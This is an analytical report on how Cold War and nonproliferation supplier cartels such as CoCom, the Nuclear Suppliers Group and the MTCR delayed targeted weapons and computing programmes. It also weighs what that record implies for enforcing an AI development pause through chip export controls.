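# How long supplier cartels have delayed weapons and technology programmes, and what that implies for an AI pause enforced through chips

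## What supplier cartels are and how they work

A supplier cartel is a group of states that sell a technology and agree to withhold it from certain buyers. Its members give up sales to keep weapons, or the means of making them, from a state they distrust, whereas an ordinary cartel restricts supply to raise prices. The first lasting example was the Coordinating Committee for Multilateral Export Controls (CoCom), which formed in 1949 and restricted sales of Western machinery and electronics to the Soviet bloc until 1994. Suppliers of nuclear equipment formed two groups in the 1970s, and suppliers of missile technology formed another in 1987. A looser body for conventional arms and industrial technology succeeded CoCom in 1996.

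The targets of supplier cartels have included the Soviet Union, China, India, Pakistan, South Africa and North Korea. Most of them eventually got much of what they wanted by building it, smuggling it or finding another seller. The current dispute is about how long denial, the refusal to sell, delayed them. This now matters for AI because states that agreed to pause development of the most advanced systems might try to impose the pause on everyone else by withholding the chips those systems need. The older cartels are the nearest thing to a record of how long such a refusal delays a buyer.

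### Why suppliers refuse, and why they do it together

The most obvious motive for a supplier cartel is military. *Findings and Key Judgments of the Panel* (1987), by a committee of experts at the US National Academies, describes CoCom's purpose as denying the Soviet Union access to technology that would narrow the gap in military systems, or at least delaying that access. Nuclear suppliers worried that a buyer would use equipment meant for power stations to make bombs. In 1982 the Reagan administration made it American policy to "hinder" the spread of missiles able to carry nuclear weapons, according to *A Marie Kondo Moment for MTCR*, published by the Washington think tank CSIS.

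One supplier can rarely deny a technology alone, because if another country sells it, the target still gets its machine and the first country's firms lose the order. *Multilateral Nuclear Export Controls After the A.Q. Khan Network* (Blackford, 2005) describes how, without common controls, each supplier assumes that somebody else will make the sale. These cartels are therefore trade pacts as well as security pacts. The Nuclear Suppliers Group (2026), the larger of the two nuclear bodies, still lists a level playing field for exporters among the benefits of its rules.

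Suppliers agree most easily when they control a choke point, an input made by so few of them that they can cut a target off from it. Chipmaking has several. According to *Hard Then, Harder Now*, a study of what CoCom's history implies for controls on China, American dominance in chip-design software and manufacturing equipment gave Washington influence over what Japan, South Korea and Taiwan export to China, as well as over its own sales. Control at the source was impractical for what the 1987 panel called "technological commodities", such as personal computers and some memory chips, because too many firms made them and too many dealers stocked them. Usually the situation is between these extremes. A few sellers stay outside the cartel, and its success depends on whether they offer a good enough substitute, which is known as foreign availability.

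The other recurring difficulty is that most of the technology is dual-use, meaning it has both civilian and military uses. Jet engines, air traffic control equipment and computers all caused arguments inside CoCom for this reason. The 1987 panel concluded that no definitive line separates critical technology from the rest, though a working system has to draw one somewhere. It imagined three officials applying the same rule. One would block only goods going straight into military systems. Another would also block automated production lines, whatever they made. A third would block subsidised grain, reasoning that cheap food frees Soviet resources for the army. The panel advised limiting controls to technologies with easily identified military uses.

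### From a shared list to a licence

Every cartel starts from a list of technical descriptions. CoCom kept three, for munitions, atomic energy and dual-use industrial goods, and the third caused nearly all the trouble. *Multilateral Export Control Policy*, a study for the US Congress (Office of Technology Assessment, 1979), reports an estimate that the embargo list grew from 86 items in November 1949 to 285 in January 1952, during the Korean War, then fell to 118 by July 1958 and stood at 149 in 1976. Politics and trade influenced its length at least as much as technology did. Buyers can also get around a list by ordering something just outside its definitions. The missile and nuclear groups responded in 2003 and 2004 with "catch-all" rules, which let a government stop an unlisted item when it has reason to think the item is going to a weapons programme.

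A list has no legal force in a member country until that country writes it into national law. A firm that wants to export a listed item then applies to its own government for a licence. Any of these groups may advise or object, but a national ministry decides whether to issue the licence.

The members then consult one another, under rules that differ a good deal between cartels. In CoCom, a government that wanted to allow an embargoed sale took the request to a weekly meeting in Paris, where approval had to be unanimous. The value of approved exceptions rose from $11 million in 1967 to $214 million in 1977. About half of the exceptions in the 1970s were American, despite the United States' reputation as the strictest member. The main reason was that American firms led the world in computers and so had the most sales that needed approval.

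The later groups reversed the procedure. A member that refuses a sale notifies the others, who are supposed to consult it before selling the same thing. This rule is known as "no undercut". CSIS describes it as a promise by all members to refuse what any one of them has refused. But the MTCR, the missile group, says on its own website that members commit only to consulting first, and its account is the more reliable one.

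After a sale, the supplier may want to know where the goods went. For equipment specially made for nuclear use, the exporter requires safeguards, meaning inspections and accounting by the International Atomic Energy Agency (IAEA), the UN's nuclear inspectorate. For dual-use goods, the buyer signs a statement of the item's use and location, but Blackford found that suppliers had few ways to verify it. The 1987 panel wanted CoCom's members to check more rigorously, both before licensing and after shipment, and thought some could do substantially better.

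Penalties are the weakest part of a supplier cartel. The cartel has no power to punish anyone, so that falls to national courts and ministries, or to the strongest member acting on its own. In the 1950s an American law, the Battle Act, threatened to end aid to any ally that shipped restricted goods to communist countries. The United States never carried out the threat, finding it easier to approve the ally's sale as an exception. Today it can cut an offending company off from American suppliers, as the first Trump administration did to the Chinese telecoms firm ZTE for breaking sanctions on Iran and North Korea. Any penalty depends on somebody noticing the violation. A summary from the early 1980s, released as the CIA's *COCOM Book Cable* (2008), described CoCom's reliance on exporters to report themselves as perhaps its greatest limitation.

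### The five bodies

**CoCom** came out of secret talks that ended in November 1949. It began work on 1 January 1950 with seven members: the United States, Britain, France, Italy, the Netherlands, Belgium and Luxembourg. Canada, West Germany, Norway and Denmark joined within months, and Japan joined in 1953. By the time it closed on 31 March 1994, it had seventeen members, according to The IT Law Wiki. It explicitly targeted the Soviet Union, its Eastern European allies and China, which for some years before 1957 faced stricter rules than the Soviet Union did. CoCom had no treaty, and the Office of Technology Assessment doubted that a written agreement had ever existed. Its decisions had to be unanimous and were not legally binding. At first, American aid kept the members in. In 1949 US aid to Western Europe came to almost $6.3 billion, while trade between Western and Eastern Europe was about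 $1.8 billion. By 1955 that trade exceeded the aid, but the allies stayed in for nearly four more decades.

**The Zangger Committee** is named after Claude Zangger, the Swiss professor who chaired its first meetings in Vienna between 1971 and 1974. The Nuclear Non-Proliferation Treaty (NPT), in force since 1970, lets its parties export nuclear material, or equipment "especially designed or prepared" to process, use or produce it, to states without nuclear weapons only if safeguards apply. The treaty does not define that equipment, so fifteen supplier states met to do so. Their "trigger list", so called because exporting anything on it triggers safeguards, appeared in September 1974. The committee has 39 members, all treaty parties able to supply items on the list, according to its paper for the 2026 treaty review, reprinted in the James Martin Center for Nonproliferation Studies' *NPT Briefing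 Book 2026* (2026). Members decide by consensus, and their understandings are not legally binding. Strictly speaking, the committee sets conditions for sales but does not forbid them, so a buyer that accepts inspection can have the equipment.

**The Nuclear Suppliers Group** (NSG) began in London in 1975, after India's 1974 nuclear test, with seven members including the United States and the Soviet Union. France and Japan, then still outside the NPT, could join because the group was not based on the treaty. It published guidelines in 1978 but did little more until 1991, when it was revived by the discovery that Iraq had a secret nuclear programme, built partly with dual-use goods that no list covered. In 1992 the members added a dual-use list and agreed to supply trigger-list items only to states that put all their nuclear activities under safeguards, with an exemption for the recognised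 nuclear powers. The group now has 48 members and works by consensus. Its guidelines are not legally binding, and each member makes its own licensing decisions. By the group's own account, almost all refusals have concerned states with nuclear programmes outside inspection.

**The Missile Technology Control Regime** (MTCR) began in April 1987, when the G7 countries announced rules they had been negotiating since 1982. It has 35 members, the most recent being India, which joined in 2016. The rules are strictest for rockets and drones able to carry 500 kilograms for 300 kilometres. According to CSIS, the weight comes from an estimate of what an early nuclear warhead would weigh, and the distance is based on the Korean peninsula, the smallest theatre in which planners expected such missiles to matter. Rockets and drones that meet this threshold, along with their main subsystems, fall into Category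 I, where members apply a "strong presumption of denial" whatever the stated purpose. Category I includes satellite launchers, since the technology is nearly the same. Category II covers components, dual-use goods and some smaller missiles, and leaves members more room. The guidelines absolutely prohibit only the export of factories for Category I items, which would create new suppliers. Members set common policy by consensus, but each decides on its own export licences, and they do not verify one another's compliance. This leaves them considerable freedom. In September 2025, for example, the US State Department announced that it would judge exports of certain drones as if they were fighter aircraft, outside the presumption of denial.

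**The Wassenaar Arrangement** replaced CoCom in 1996 and is the loosest of the five. The Wassenaar Arrangement (1996) said in its founding text that it was not directed against any state or group of states. Members keep common lists of conventional arms and dual-use technology and exchange information about what they sell, but each decides alone whether to sell it. The Wassenaar Arrangement's *Statement Issued by the Plenary Chair on 2025 Outcomes* (2025) lists 42 participants, including Russia and Ukraine. Changes to the common lists need consensus, so Russia, once the main target of CoCom, can veto them. The Stockholm International Peace Research Institute (SIPRI) reports that Russian vetoes led a growing number of states, and the European Union, to adopt the blocked controls on their own in parallel. China belongs to both nuclear groups but not to the MTCR or Wassenaar. A diplomat quoted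 in *Wassenaar Arrangement* (2026), a report in the Malaysian newspaper The Star, said that China had never applied to join Wassenaar.

| Body | Began | Members | Covers | Named target | Who approves a sale |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| CoCom | 1949, ended 1994 | 17 at the end | Arms, atomic energy, dual-use industrial goods | Soviet bloc and China | Exporting state, after unanimous consent to an exception |
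| Zangger Committee | 1971 | 39 | Nuclear material and purpose-built equipment | None | Exporting state |
| Nuclear Suppliers Group | 1975 | 48 | The same, plus technology and dual-use goods | None | Exporting state, after consulting any member that refused |
| MTCR | 1987 | 35 | Missiles, large drones and their parts | None | Exporting state, after consulting any member that refused |
| Wassenaar Arrangement | 1996 | 42 | Conventional arms, dual-use goods | None | Exporting state |

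### Preventing, delaying and keeping ahead

Whether denial works depends on its aim, which officials have tended to leave vague. "Deny, or at least delay" covers two aims, and "hinder" could cover many more.

Prevention means that the target never gets the technology or gives up trying. It is the easiest aim to judge, because one successful test by the target shows that prevention has failed. Delay is a more modest aim, and means that the target gets the technology later than it would have if suppliers had sold freely. The difference between those two dates is the counterfactual delay. Its value depends on what else happens in the meantime. Part of Blackford's complaint about the nuclear controls of the early 2000s was that they might not slow a buyer long enough for inspectors to do their part.

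Keeping a lead is a different aim, because it depends on the progress of both the leader and the target. The technology gap is the number of years the target trails the leader at a given moment, whatever the cause. It can widen because the leader has sped up or because the target's own economy uses what it has poorly. The 1987 panel held that the West had to innovate at home as well as block exports to keep its lead.

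A hypothetical case shows the difference between prevention, the gap between two countries, and the delay an embargo causes. Suppose the leading country builds a certain computer in 1963. Its rival would have built one in 1970 with free access to Western parts, but under an embargo builds it in 1973. The embargo did not prevent the rival from building the computer, but delayed it by three years. The other seven years of the ten-year gap would have existed without the embargo.

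The length of the delay also depends on which milestone is measured. A target might smuggle in enough parts to build a prototype with hardly any delay, then spend years failing to produce it in quantity. Or it might lose years on the first machine and none on the second, because by then it makes the parts itself. For each case, we therefore need to ask how long the refusal to sell delayed the programme, and at which milestone.

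## How years of delay are estimated

Counterfactual delay, D, is the date on which a programme reached a milestone under an embargo, minus the date on which it would have done so with free sales:

D = T(denied) − T(free sale)

Historians can often find the first date, because a test explosion or a working computer leaves records, but nobody can observe the second, T(free sale), because the suppliers refused to sell. Most disputes about what an embargo achieved are therefore about T(free sale).

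D can also be zero, or negative if the refusal leads a government to fund an industry it would otherwise have neglected. If the target gives up, there is no T(denied), so D is undefined.

*Export Controls and Nonproliferation Policy* (1994), by Congress's Office of Technology Assessment, argued that controls could give diplomacy and other measures more time to work, but that the delay was "probably impossible to quantify, or even to estimate qualitatively". It suggested that without controls, Iraq might have built nuclear weapons before it invaded Kuwait, and South Africa might have built dozens of bombs instead of six. It also suggested that refusals to supply Argentina and Brazil had probably slowed both countries until they were ready to accept non-proliferation rules. These claims are plausible, but none includes an estimate in years. The South African example is more about quantity than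 time, because a shortage that held the country to six bombs might not have delayed the first one.

Because the effect of controls is so hard to observe, a lack of evidence gives sceptics only a weak reason to put it at zero. *Mutually Assured Deregulation* (2025), for example, cites a review of historical studies that found no "substantial evidence" that Cold War controls had a significant effect on Soviet technology.

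People have still tried to estimate T(free sale), using the target's own plans, the experience of other countries, expert judgement, and models of the project.

### The target's own plans

The simplest method compares the schedule that a target drew up before the refusal with what happened. Suppose a ministry planned to open a plant in 1976 and opened it in 1981. If the plan was realistic, the refusal can explain at most five years of delay. Planners of large projects tend to be optimistic, so the true figure is probably lower. But it could be higher if officials expected trouble with suppliers and allowed for it in the schedule, because the planned date would then already include part of the delay.

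Internal progress reports can also mislead. *Nuclear Latency and Nuclear Proliferation* (Sagan, 2010), a study of how quickly states could build a bomb, describes how a culture of fear in Saddam Hussein's Iraq led laboratory officials to exaggerate their progress.

Purchasing records are firmer evidence. In the 1980s French intelligence obtained Soviet documents, known as the Farewell papers, about the hunt for Western technology. The 1987 panel discussed them in the National Academies' *An Assessment of U.S. National Security Export Controls*. Soviet buyers met only about a third of their requirements each year, which suggests that they often waited for what they wanted. Yet 70 percent of the Western items they sought and obtained were under some form of export control, and the share was the same in 1981–85 as in 1976–80, when controls were looser. The panel said it "is not known" how far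 the waiting delayed new weapons. A purchasing record can show that a machine came two years late, but not whether the weapons designers had other work to do in the meantime.

### Other countries' experience

Another approach is to find a similar country that could buy freely and see how long its programme took. If it took eight years and the embargoed country's took eleven, the embargo may have delayed the programme by three years.

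A similar country is hard to find because suppliers choose whom to refuse, and they seldom refuse their friends. The two countries may therefore differ in wealth, industry and access to foreign universities as well as in what they could buy. Nor has any country built nuclear weapons in complete isolation, which would provide another comparison. Sagan, drawing on the work of Itty Abraham, points out that every nuclear-armed state, including the United States and the Soviet Union, had some outside help.

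Cross-country studies of nuclear programmes do not remove the problem by averaging. Sagan objected that one such study, by the Pacific Northwest National Laboratory, averaged advanced industrial states with much poorer ones and ignored the tightening of export controls over time. A country that started in 1990 faced a stricter market than one that started in 1960, so an average of the two is a poor estimate for either.

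### Expert judgement

Intelligence analysts and engineers have usually estimated the technology gap, and most figures for Soviet computing are of this kind. Turning a gap into a delay requires an estimate of T(free sale), which nobody can observe. The estimate of the gap may also be wrong. After the 1991 Gulf War, Iraq's secret nuclear programme turned out to be much closer to a weapon than the CIA had estimated.

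A 1985 study for the US Defense Department tried to put a dollar value on blocking exports. The 1987 panel described it as the only major attempt up to that time to quantify the benefits of export controls. Military and technical experts picked out 79 cases involving important, advanced technology from a sample consisting mainly of licence applications that Washington had rejected in 1983 and 1984. They estimated that approving these sales would have saved the Soviet Union between $6.6 billion and $13.3 billion over 13 years.

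The panel criticised the estimates because the experts had not checked whether the Soviets could get the technology elsewhere or whether they could have used it. The experts had also treated every refused licence as a successful denial, an assumption that becomes less realistic with each passing year. The panel asked the Defense Department for the data behind the estimates but did not receive it. Even if the totals were right, they would be in dollars, and converting them into years of delay would require knowing which Soviet projects were waiting for the goods.

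### Models of the project

To build a project model, an analyst lists the tasks, estimates how long each takes, and notes which must finish before others can start. The longest chain of dependent tasks, called the critical path, sets the finishing date.

Suppose a project has two branches that can run side by side, one taking five years and the other three. Assembly takes another year and can't start until both are finished, so the project takes six years. The team on the shorter branch has two years to spare.

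| What suppliers refuse | Long branch | Short branch | Assembly | Total | Delay |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Nothing | 5 years | 3 years | 1 year | 6 years | None |
| An item on the short branch, adding two years | 5 years | 5 years | 1 year | 6 years | None |
| An item on the long branch, adding two years | 7 years | 3 years | 1 year | 8 years | 2 years |
| The same item, when a substitute route takes six years | 6 years | 3 years | 1 year | 7 years | 1 year |

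A two-year refusal on the short branch doesn't delay the project, because it only uses up the spare time. A three-year refusal there would delay it by one year. On the long branch, each year of refusal delays the project by a year until the builder has a better alternative. If a six-year substitute route is available from the start, even a permanent refusal would delay the project by only one year.

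The delay also depends on whether the builder foresees the refusal. Suppose it comes as a surprise after three years' work on the long branch. A substitute route started from scratch would finish nine years into the project. The builder would finish sooner by waiting out the refusal and completing the long branch seven years in, so the whole project takes eight years. The refusal then delays the project by two years, compared with one if the builder had foreseen it.

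In his master's thesis at the Naval Postgraduate School, *How to Optimally Interdict a Belligerent Project to Develop a Nuclear Weapon* (2004), US Navy lieutenant Eric Skroch applied this reasoning to an imaginary state building its first bomb. In his model, the builder can pay to speed up some tasks and choose between alternative routes to some milestones. An opponent with limited means picks the tasks whose disruption would delay the bomb most.

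Without interference, the builder finishes in 260 weeks, or five years. The opponent's best secret plan extends this to 340 weeks, a delay of 80 weeks. If the builder can see the interference and adapt, the opponent's best plan extends it to 324.4 weeks, a delay of about 64 weeks, or 15 months.

An export control is closer to the visible case, because governments publish their lists and a buyer soon learns of a refusal. But the fifteen-month figure assumes an opponent who can also bomb or sabotage facilities and tempt key staff to leave, so it does not estimate the effect of an embargo alone. In the model, an opponent with the same resources who could only block shipments would cause no more delay, and probably less. Skroch called the case illustrative and warned that nobody had validated the computer programs. The useful result is that a builder who saw the interference avoided about a fifth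 of the delay that secret interference would have caused.

*On the Complexity of Delaying an Adversary's Project* (Brown, Carlyle and colleagues, 2005) covers the problem in general terms, for any project manager facing an opponent with a limited budget. *Interdicting a Nuclear-Weapons Project* (Brown, Carlyle and colleagues, 2009) covers the nuclear case. In *Interdiction Games on Markovian PERT Networks* (Gutin, Kuhn and Wiesemann, 2015), the builder tries to minimise the project's expected length while the opponent tries to maximise it. Better mathematics helps an analyst find the most damaging plan, but the estimated delay still depends on the task times used as inputs.

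Those times often come from American experience, and Sagan argues that this can bias the estimate in either direction. The estimate will be too short if a new nuclear state is less competent than the American laboratories were. It will be too long if the state skips much of the testing and safety work that American designers considered normal, or if it has already done some of the work in secret.

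*Swords from Plowshares*, a 1977 book by Albert Wohlstetter and colleagues that Sagan reviews, gave engineering estimates of one year to a first bomb for the best-prepared states, four years for those with a reactor but no separated bomb material, and at least six for those starting from nothing. Sagan thought the six-year figure particularly low because it seemed to assume a helpful world market and no new political obstacles. Those assumptions weaken the figure as a forecast but make it a closer estimate of T(free sale) than most, although it is based on American competence and urgency.

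### Everything else that slows a programme

Embargoed programmes also run late for ordinary reasons, the most basic of which is how badly the government wants the result. Robert Harney, who helped Skroch with the case study, later published a version of it with colleagues, which Sagan also discusses. In that version, a state working at a normal pace needs about 338 weeks, and one on a crash programme needs 260. The 78-week difference is almost exactly the delay that the best secret interference caused in Skroch's model. An analyst who mistook a relaxed programme for an urgent one could wrongly attribute a year and a half of delay to the embargo.

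Political will also changes over time, and leaders may be ambivalent from the start. In Egypt in the 1960s, Gamal Abdel Nasser gave the nuclear programme a small budget and low priority, partly because its head was an ally of his chief rival. Other programmes were badly run. Elena Ceaușescu, the wife of Romania's president, ran the country's unsuccessful programme and hired scientists largely for their willingness to promote her for the Nobel Prize in chemistry. Bad government does not reliably explain delays either, since Iraq under Saddam Hussein made more progress than the CIA expected and North Korea went on to test a bomb.

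Attacks are easier to spot because they happen on known dates. Israel bombed Iraq's Osirak reactor in 1981, and any time Iraq lost there was due to the attack, not the suppliers' restrictions.

A shortage of money is the cause of delay that is hardest to separate from the embargo, because an embargo raises costs. The Office of Technology Assessment pointed out that even a leaky embargo makes a buyer look for an unscrupulous seller, who may supply only small quantities and no spare parts. The buyer may have to use a more expensive method of production. Western intelligence believed that the Soviet Union paid at least twice the market price for technology it bought illegally. If a programme then stalls because its budget has run out, the embargo is partly to blame, even though only the lack of funds will appear in the records.

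On the whole, these other causes lead people to overstate D, because anyone who attributes all of a programme's lateness to the suppliers also counts delays caused by bad management and budget cuts.

### The states that never start

The opposite error comes from looking only at countries that went ahead. *The Secret Success of Nonproliferation Sanctions* (Miller, 2014) argues that sanctions against nuclear programmes look like failures because they work mostly by deterring countries from starting one. Leaders who depend heavily on the United States foresee the penalty and never start, so those who do start are mostly the ones with little to lose. This is a selection effect, because the threat of sanctions determines which cases are left to study.

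Nicholas Miller, a political scientist, tested the idea using a global sample of countries from 1950 to 2000 and a new data set of American sanctions episodes. He measured a country's dependence by its trade with the United States, the aid it received, and the American troops on its soil. Congress had made the threat of sanctions credible with laws in the mid-1970s, so he compared dependent states before and after 1976 and found that they were less likely to pursue nuclear weapons afterwards. In his doctoral thesis, Miller (2014) concluded that this deterrence largely accounts for the decline in new programmes. Nearly a dozen states began one between 1960 and 1980, and only a couple have done so since, according to Brown University's *Nicholas Miller*.

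Sanctions that the United States actually imposed succeeded in only 3 of 22 cases, according to *Roundtable XI-9* (Saunders, Coe and colleagues, 2019), a set of reviews of Miller's later book. Matthew Fuhrmann, one of the reviewers, compares judging sanctions by these cases to judging a speed limit by the drivers who get tickets, when its main effect is on those who slow down. South Korea and Taiwan did give way after starting weapons programmes. Miller argues that they had begun before the threat was credible and so had not expected the penalty.

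Fuhrmann was less sure that American law deserved all the credit. The NPT was only a few years old at the time, so any comparison of the years before and after 1976 may also reflect its effects. Miller accounted for whether each country had ratified the treaty and found much the same pattern, but the treaty may have changed expectations even among countries outside it. Julia Macdonald, another reviewer, saw a similar problem with the Nuclear Suppliers Group, which formed at about the same time as the American laws.

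Miller's evidence is also an imperfect guide to supplier cartels, because he studied the threat of losing American trade, aid and military support, which is a much heavier penalty than being unable to buy a particular machine. The Office of Technology Assessment thought it "logical to assume" that export controls also deterred some governments, but saw no way to estimate how many. Export controls probably do have a deterrent effect, but probably a smaller one than the sanctions in Miller's data.

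A list of known delays understates a cartel's overall effect because it leaves out every country that never tried. This selection effect matters less when predicting how long a refusal would delay a determined buyer, because determined buyers are the ones on the list. Many of them expected the refusal and went ahead anyway, so they had time to look for other sellers and substitute routes. Their delays should therefore be shorter than those of a buyer taken by surprise.

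## Soviet computers and microelectronics under CoCom, 1949 to 1994

The Soviet Union faced CoCom's controls on electronics for more than forty years, although it had not started far behind. By the early 1950s its engineers had built a working electronic computer, as had engineers in Britain, West Germany, France and Sweden. The American lead over all of them then grew quickly and was overwhelming by the mid-1960s. Western European countries adapted by buying American machines and letting American firms into their markets. CoCom largely denied the Soviet Union that option, so it had to build, copy or steal much of what Western Europe could buy.

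### Four decades of loosening and tightening

The first embargo was broad. During the Korean War, American officials wanted to weaken the whole Soviet "war economy", not only the armed forces. According to Galeev and Sastry's *The Cold War History of Export Controls*, the early lists even covered typewriters. America's allies wanted more trade, and by the 1960s CoCom's members had narrowed the embargo to militarily significant goods. In *Hard Then, Harder Now*, Jennifer Lind and Michael Mastanduno judge that CoCom worked reasonably well in that decade.

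CoCom's members enforced its controls less strictly in the 1970s, when détente made trade with Moscow politically acceptable. Exceptions rose to thousands a year. The Nixon administration let an American company, Bryant Grinder, sell the Soviets precision machines for making ball bearings, which probably helped them improve their missile guidance. American and West German firms helped build the most advanced Soviet semiconductor plant. As Washington asked for more exceptions, other members did the same, and some ignored CoCom altogether.

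In 1976 a Pentagon task force led by Fred Bucy of the chipmaker Texas Instruments argued that Western export controls should focus more on design and manufacturing know-how than on the products themselves. This was sensible engineering advice, but it made the embargo harder to keep narrow because civilian and military factories use the same know-how. The task force even wanted to control ordinary commercial computers, because it believed their widespread use would prepare Soviet society to exploit advanced technology.

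Détente ended when the Soviet Union invaded Afghanistan in 1979. Some of its troops rode in trucks from a plant that Western firms had helped to equip. The United States pressed its partners for tighter controls, including on personal computers that anybody could buy in a shop. An American customs officer abroad told the 1987 National Academies panel that he and his colleagues spent most of their time "chasing after PCs". Tighter controls also divided the allies. After Poland declared martial law in 1981, Washington extended its sanctions to European companies supplying a Soviet pipeline, and European governments told the companies to ignore the sanctions.

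In 1990, four years before CoCom closed, its members lifted export controls on most personal computers. By then, Soviet buyers could already get them legally from Taiwan and South Korea, according to the National Academies' *Evidence on the Acquisition of Sensitive Western Technology* (1991).

### How the Soviet Union got round the controls

Soviet officials bought Western technology openly where they could. The CIA's *Soviet Acquisitions of Western Technology and Its National Security Implications* (1982) describes how the State Committee for Science and Technology allocated scarce foreign currency to legal purchases and assigned the intelligence services to obtain what could not be bought legally. In 1963 the KGB had set up a unit for such work, Directorate T, whose mission included improving Soviet production of integrated circuits. By the early 1980s, Lind and Mastanduno report, about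 a thousand KGB agents worldwide were trying to steal foreign technology, including about sixty working from the Soviet consulate near Silicon Valley and a hundred from the embassy in Tokyo.

Front companies moved much of the equipment. The National Academies' *Evidence on the Technology Transfer Problem*, a chapter of the 1987 study, describes the network of Richard Mueller, a West German who at one point reportedly had more than 75 firms in Western Europe and the United States. In 1983 his firms in South Africa and West Germany bought seven large VAX computers, an American model useful for designing chips. Swedish and West German authorities seized much of the shipment in transit, but some reached the Soviet Union.

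Some of the other routes were legal. Neutral European countries and newly industrialising ones, such as India, Singapore and Brazil, did not belong to CoCom. Many of them did not recognise or enforce limits on reselling Western goods, and some were starting to make comparable goods themselves.

The Soviet Union also copied Western computers on a large scale. From 1969 it worked with its Eastern European allies on a family of computers called Ryad, and this programme made up nearly all their work on general-purpose machines, civil and military. The CIA's *Use of Western Technology in the Ryad Computers* (1980) found that the designers had patterned the series on IBM's 360 and 370 computers.

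The Farewell papers, which a KGB officer with that code name passed to the West in 1981, contain the best evidence of what these efforts achieved. Between 1976 and 1980 the acquisition programme fully met more than 3,500 requests for hardware and documents, about half the total. Soviet intelligence and its Eastern European partners accounted for 60 to 70 percent of these successes. The two ministries that gained most calculated that the programme had saved them $800 million in research, or more than 100,000 person-years of work.

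The embargo leaked badly, since 70 percent of the items the Soviets acquired were controlled goods, but that share does not measure how much the controls kept out. The National Academies panel also warned that Soviet officials may have exaggerated their successes to please their superiors. The labour saving is also hard to convert into a delay, because thousands of researchers work at the same time and 100,000 person-years could be a few calendar years or none. The panel considered espionage the most valuable channel, and export controls do little to stop spies. The papers did give Washington a list of what the Soviets wanted, which it used in some cases to supply sabotaged equipment and faulty designs.

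### Toshiba and Kongsberg

In CoCom's most notorious failure, the Japanese company Toshiba Machine sold the Soviet Union a few high-precision milling machines in the early 1980s. Kongsberg Våpenfabrikk, a Norwegian state-owned firm, supplied the computerised controls and wrote software for them. According to the National Academies, the Soviets used the machines to mass-produce quieter propellers, which made their submarines and warships substantially harder to detect and track.

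The sellers shipped the goods directly rather than through a third country. According to Galeev and Sastry, Japan's trade ministry registered the machines as older models outside CoCom's lists, and Norway's recorded the Norwegian share as spare parts for a civilian plant. Toshiba had earlier turned the Soviet buyers away, but it reconsidered when it learned that French firms were selling them similar equipment. The French government's excuse was that its machines were only slightly over the limit and that CoCom did not work very well anyway.

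The case caused an uproar in Washington when it became public in 1987. The following year Congress passed a law that barred companies convicted of such sales from the American market for two to five years.

The Bucy task force called machines of this kind "keystone equipment" because factories use them to make other things in quantity. A smuggled computer adds only its own capacity, but a few good machine tools can remove a bottleneck for a whole industry. None of these accounts estimates how long Soviet shipyards would have needed to make such propellers without the machines, so they don't show how much delay a successful refusal would have caused.

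### How far behind, and how much of it was the embargo

Maurice Mountain, who directed the Defense Department's export controls, estimated in 1978 that controls on electronics had contributed to an American lead of about two to five years, but he had a reason to think well of his own programme. Philip Hanson, an academic who wrote a standard study of Soviet purchases of Western technology, concluded in 1981 that the embargo was "probably" an important constraint on Soviet military power because it helped to delay progress. His conclusion is more disinterested support for some delay, but it does not include an estimate of its length.

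In 1985 the Defense Department published *Soviet Acquisition of Militarily Significant Western Technology*, a white paper from the intelligence agencies that drew on the Farewell papers. Lind and Mastanduno cite it for the department's finding that Soviet acquisitions had cut the American lead in microelectronics from 10–12 years in the mid-1970s to 4–6 years in the mid-1980s. The department wanted stricter controls at the time, and a shrinking lead helped its case.

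Mountain's estimate is hard to reconcile with the white paper's. He put the lead at no more than five years in 1978, but the department's later estimate implies it was closer to ten. They may have been measuring different things, since a laboratory can make a good chip years before a factory can mass-produce it.

Other official assessments disagreed about both the size of the gap and whether it was narrowing. A 1983 National Intelligence Estimate, in the CIA's *Declassification Review of NIE 11-12-83, Volumes I and II*, held that the Soviets had narrowed the American lead in nearly all key technologies. The CIA's *Soviet Computer Technology* (1985) was subtitled "Little Prospect for Catching Up". The 1987 panel found no sign that the gap in dual-use technology was closing.

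| Source | Date | Field | Soviet lag |
|---|---|---|---|
| Mountain | 1978 | Electronics | 2–5 years |
| CIA | 1983 | Technology for future weapons | About 5 years overall, up to 15 in parts of computing |
| CIA | 1985 | General-purpose computers | At least 3 years in internal memory, more than 10 in magnetic storage |
| Department of Defense | 1985 | Microelectronics | 10–12 years in the mid-1970s, 4–6 in the mid-1980s |
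| National Academies | 1987 | Most dual-use technology | 5–10 years |
| National Academies | 1991 | Most key technologies | At least 5–10 years |

The 1991 study also reported that the United States was ahead in 15 of 20 military technologies in 1990, compared with 13 in 1986. But the 1990 list left out nuclear warheads, where the countries had been level, and counted materials as two entries instead of one.

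All these figures are technology gaps, and a gap only limits how long the delay can have been. A buyer can't have a machine before the seller has made it, so T(free sale) cannot be earlier than T(leader), the date on which the leading country reached the same milestone:

D = T(denied) − T(free sale) ≤ T(denied) − T(leader) = technology gap

If the Soviet Union was five to ten years behind the United States, the embargo could have delayed it by at most that long. The delay would have been that long only if unrestricted sales had let the Soviets keep up.

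The first American commercial supercomputer was delivered in 1976, and the CIA did not expect the Soviets to have one until 1985 at the earliest. If a Soviet institute with enough money could otherwise have bought one by 1978, then on the CIA's estimate the embargo delayed Soviet ownership by at least seven years. Supercomputers were unusually easy to control. The 1987 panel thought an absolute embargo was possible only for very expensive items that existed in small numbers, such as supercomputers.

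CoCom probably delayed Soviet computer manufacturing by much less than the full gap between Soviet and American makers. Western Europe's computer makers fell far behind the American ones in the 1950s and 1960s without facing an embargo, and Soviet manufacturers would probably have fallen behind without one too.

The Defense Department's estimate of the lead fell by six years, from 10–12 years to 4–6, and this fall is supposed to show what the Soviets gained from the technology they acquired. If that is right, a watertight embargo might have held them back roughly six years longer. The fall does not measure how much the actual, leaky embargo delayed them compared with free sales.

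### What the planned economy could absorb

Lind and Mastanduno argue that the Soviet Union's worst obstacle was its own economy, which could not absorb the technology it obtained. Factory managers had production quotas, and installing new equipment interrupted work and put those quotas at risk. If they kept their old equipment, no competitor could take their customers. Secrecy kept laboratories from sharing results with one another and with the factories that needed them. Smuggled computers also did not necessarily go where they were most useful. Galeev and Sastry cite Soviet archives in which a truck plant, military factories, the state travel agency and the Soviet Olympic Committee all pursued the same IBM computer, sometimes outbidding one another.

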